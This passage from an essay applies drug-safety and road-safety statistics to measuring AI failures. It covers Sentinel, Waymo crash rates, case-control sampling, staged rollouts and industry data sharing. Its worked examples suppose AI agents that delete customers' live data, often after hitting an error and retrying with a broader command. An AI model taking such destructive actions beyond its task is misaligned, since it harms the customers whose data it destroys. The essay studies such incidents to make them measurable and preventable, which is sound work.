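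The blood thinner dabigatran was an early test. After its approval in 2010, the FDA received far more reports of serious bleeding for it than for warfarin, the older drug it was replacing. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, so they may not have bothered to report it. The reports made dabigatran look more likely to cause bleeding, but in the pilot version of Sentinel, its new users had about 1.6 stomach or bowel bleeds per 100,000 days of treatment, compared with 3.5 for new users of warfarin.

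That first comparison didn't adjust for differences between the patients. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 older Medicare patients did, and it found that dabigatran *raised* the risk of stomach and bowel bleeding by 28% while cutting the risk of bleeding in the skull by about two thirds. Usage data had corrected for uneven reporting, but correcting for confounding required comparing similar patients.

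### Robotaxis and their miles

Automated driving is the area of AI with the best public figures on both failures and use. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, including many with only minor damage. NHTSA publishes the reports, but several may describe the same crash, because a vehicle's manufacturer and its operator may each report it and companies send in updated versions. Analysts therefore have to group the reports by incident before they can count crashes. The order doesn't require companies to state their mileage, so analysts can't calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

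Waymo fills that gap by publishing its mileage. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

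Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because denser areas have more crashes. They also adjusted the injury rate for human drivers upward, since NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes.

Waymo's injury-crash rate is fairly similar across cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The estimated reduction therefore ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. The correction for unreported crashes affects the estimate less than location does. Without it, the injury benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

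The comparison is open to reasonable objections. Waymo supplies the mileage and designed the analysis, although the crash reports are mandatory, the data are public, and journals have reviewed the methods. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, and it covers all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones. Waymo agrees that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but says nobody has good local figures on how far unimpaired drivers travel. When Waymo can't get a police report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown" for serious injury, so a few crashes may be missing from the top row.

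These problems could change the size of the benefit but are unlikely to reverse it. The estimated human injury rate would have to be more than five times the true rate for Waymo to be no safer on that measure.

But this result reflects the whole service, including many software versions, the sensors and the choice of streets, so it can't show which property of the driving software prevents crashes. Results by type of crash offer some clues. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes, perhaps because a car can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

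### Sampling ordinary sessions

A developer that wants to study a particular behavior may have to read transcripts, and nobody can read 10 million of them. A case-control study avoids the need to read them all by comparing all the known incidents with a sample of ordinary use.

Say a developer has found 200 sessions in which its agent deleted live data, and draws 800 ordinary sessions at random from the same months. Coders check whether the agent in each session hit an error and retried with a broader command. They find that it did in half of the incidents and a quarter of the ordinary sessions.

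| | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary sessions | 200 | 600 |

The odds ratio is (100 ÷ 100) ÷ (200 ÷ 600) = 3, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.2 to 4.1. Ten times as many ordinary sessions would narrow the interval only slightly, to 2.3–4.0, because the 200 incidents limit the precision.

This method compares deletions with ordinary use, rather than with other recorded failures as disproportionality analysis does, so the developer can learn something about risk from the result.

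What the 3 estimates depends on how the developer drew the ordinary sessions:

- If it drew them from all sessions, including any that ended in an incident, the odds ratio estimates the ratio of risks per session.
- If it drew from all moments of use, so that longer sessions had a greater chance of selection, it estimates the ratio of rates per hour.
- If it drew only from sessions without an incident, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of risks as long as incidents are rare. With failures in 40% and 20% of sessions, the true ratio would be 2 but the odds ratio 2.7.

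A developer that knows how many sessions it had in total can also estimate the rates themselves. With 10 million sessions, about 2.5 million would have the feature. The rates would then be 40 deletions per million sessions with the feature and about 13 per million without it.

This assumes that neither sample over-represents the feature. If the 200 incidents came from the press, and journalists preferred stories about reckless agents, the feature would be more common among them than among incidents in general. The incidents should come from the developer's own logs, and the people coding the sessions shouldn't know which ones ended badly.

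Confounding can still create much of the difference. Here are the same 1,000 sessions, split by what the agent had access to.

| Access | Incidents with and without the feature | Ordinary sessions with and without it | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live data | 90 and 60 | 120 and 120 | 1.5 |
| Mainly test copies | 10 and 40 | 80 and 480 | 1.5 |
| All | 100 and 100 | 200 and 600 | 3 |

Agents with greater access to live data retried more often and had more chances to destroy something important. When the developer compares agents with similar access, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. The agents may also differ in ways the logs don't record.

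### Comparing versions while people use them

Another way to deal with differences between customers is to compare each customer with itself. Drug-safety researchers do this with patients, comparing periods on and off a drug. An agent's developer could do the same with customers who used the old version for four weeks and the new one for the next four. If 100 of them each had one deletion, 40 under the old version and 60 under the new, the rate ratio would be 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, assuming they used both versions equally. If they gave the new version 20% more tasks, the ratio would fall to 1.25.

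This calculation leaves out customers who had no deletions, and it isn't affected by anything about a customer that stays the same, such as a careless IT department. It doesn't account for things that change over time. For example, customers may trust the agent more by the second month and give it wider permissions, which would make the new version look worse. Customers who lose a database in the first month may also cancel, so the developer never observes them on the new version. Upgrading customers on different dates helps with the problem of growing trust, because the developer can compare, in the same week, customers who have switched with those who haven't.

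Traffic researchers use a method called quasi-induced exposure when they don't know how much each group drives. They look at two-car crashes in which police blamed one driver. The other driver is roughly a random pick from the drivers on the road, so the blameless drivers can represent everyone driving. If drivers under 25 make up 30% of those blamed but 10% of the blameless, they probably cause about three times as many crashes as their share of driving would predict.

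For AI agents, an outage at a storage provider could serve the same purpose as the blameless driver, since it interrupts whatever tasks are running. If model A was running 40% of the interrupted tasks but accounts for 70% of deletions, its deletion rate relative to the other models is (70 ÷ 30) ÷ (40 ÷ 60) = 3.5. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI incidents. It would give only a relative rate, measured against running time, and it assumes that outages affect all models equally and that customers are equally likely to report them whichever model they use. An agent that saves its work often might get through an outage without anyone noticing an interruption, so its use would be underestimated. Traffic researchers have a similar worry, because skilled drivers avoid some of the crashes that other drivers would have caused.

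A randomised staged rollout needs the fewest assumptions. Developers often release a new version to a small share of customers first. If they choose those customers at random and keep the rest on the old version for the same weeks, the two groups should differ only by chance, apart from the version they use. The developer should assign whole customers, not single tasks, because people change their habits when an agent changes. It should also count each customer under the version it was assigned, even if the customer later switched back. Otherwise, if customers switched back because they had trouble with the new version, their later problems would be counted under the old one.

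The main difficulty is that serious failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4 to 2 deletions per 10,000 tasks, a developer needs about 118,000 tasks on each version. For a fall from 4 to 2 per *million*, it needs nearly 12 million on each, and more because one customer's tasks tend to resemble each other. Also counting near misses would let the developer detect a change sooner, provided the new version doesn't change how often a near miss turns into a loss. Developers should also agree, before they start comparing versions, on how much extra harm would make them stop.

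### When everything changes at once

Even a perfect rollout measures only the combined effect of all the changes in a new version. The new version may stop when it hits an error, remember more of the conversation, and have different training data and a rewritten system prompt. If deletions fall from 4 to 2 per 10,000 tasks, all four changes could be responsible, or one could have prevented more than 2 deletions per 10,000 tasks while another caused some. Including more customers would make the estimate of the total effect more precise, but it wouldn't show how much each change contributed.

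Having only a few models to compare seriously limits what incident data can show about model properties. A study of 10 million sessions that all ran on five models has only five combinations of properties to compare. Those properties also tend to change together. Newer models are usually more capable and work for longer without help, and customers give them wider access, so an analyst who finds more deletions with more persistent models could be seeing the effect of any of these differences.

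Separating the effects of these properties requires versions in which the properties vary independently. A third version that stops at errors but keeps the old memory, data and prompt would help a lot. If its rate were 2.1, stopping at errors would explain most of the fall, but if its rate were 3.8, most of the fall would have some other explanation.

Developers can easily create some of this variation by randomly changing the system prompt, memory or permissions while keeping the model the same. Products that route requests between models could choose at random whenever either model would do, which would show how the models differ under the same software. Properties that come from training are harder to vary because doing so requires the training ablations described earlier. Developers could then test the resulting models on ordinary work in a small rollout.

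Many companies build products on the same model with different instructions and tools. Comparing these products is less useful than it looks because customers choose which ones they use, which confounds the comparison.

### Who could hold the data

AI companies have most of the data for these studies, but it's scattered. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of harm are spread across developers, cloud providers and the companies that build products on a model, so no single actor can see them all. Matias and Zhang argue that incident reporting should cover the whole chain of deployment, because developers can't easily observe open-weight models in use. Usage counts would have to cover the whole chain too.

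Privacy limits what companies can share. Transcripts contain customers' code, emails and medical questions, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymised data. But many useful figures don't require transcripts. A monthly count of tasks by model version and type of access, for example, contains no conversations. Sentinel's approach would work well for a case-control study. Each company could code its own sample using shared definitions and return only the table. An outsider would still need to check some of the coding, because the company has an interest in the answer.

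Commercial secrecy may be harder to deal with. Competitors could use usage figures to see which customers a company is winning, and failure rates to decide what to advertise. Aviation dealt with this by having an intermediary publish only combined results, but ASIAS combines data from hundreds of operators, and only a handful of companies develop the leading AI models. If three companies contributed, each could subtract its own figures from the total to get the combined figures for the other two. If one of those two were much larger than the other, the combined figures would be close to its own.

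The goals of finding hazards and comparing companies also conflict. ASIAS and Data4Safety persuaded airlines to take part by promising not to use the data against them. An AI programme with the same promise could show that a certain kind of permission is dangerous, but a hospital couldn't use it to learn which company's agent deletes the most records. NHTSA, by contrast, publishes crash reports with the companies' names. It's probably best to have both, with compulsory public figures on use and serious harm, and a confidential programme for the detailed logs that companies would otherwise fight to withhold.

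Companies could start without an intermediary by publishing how many tasks each model version performed each month and how many of those involved live data, much as Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive in each city. Dividing the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database by those figures would still underestimate failure rates, because many failures are never recorded there.
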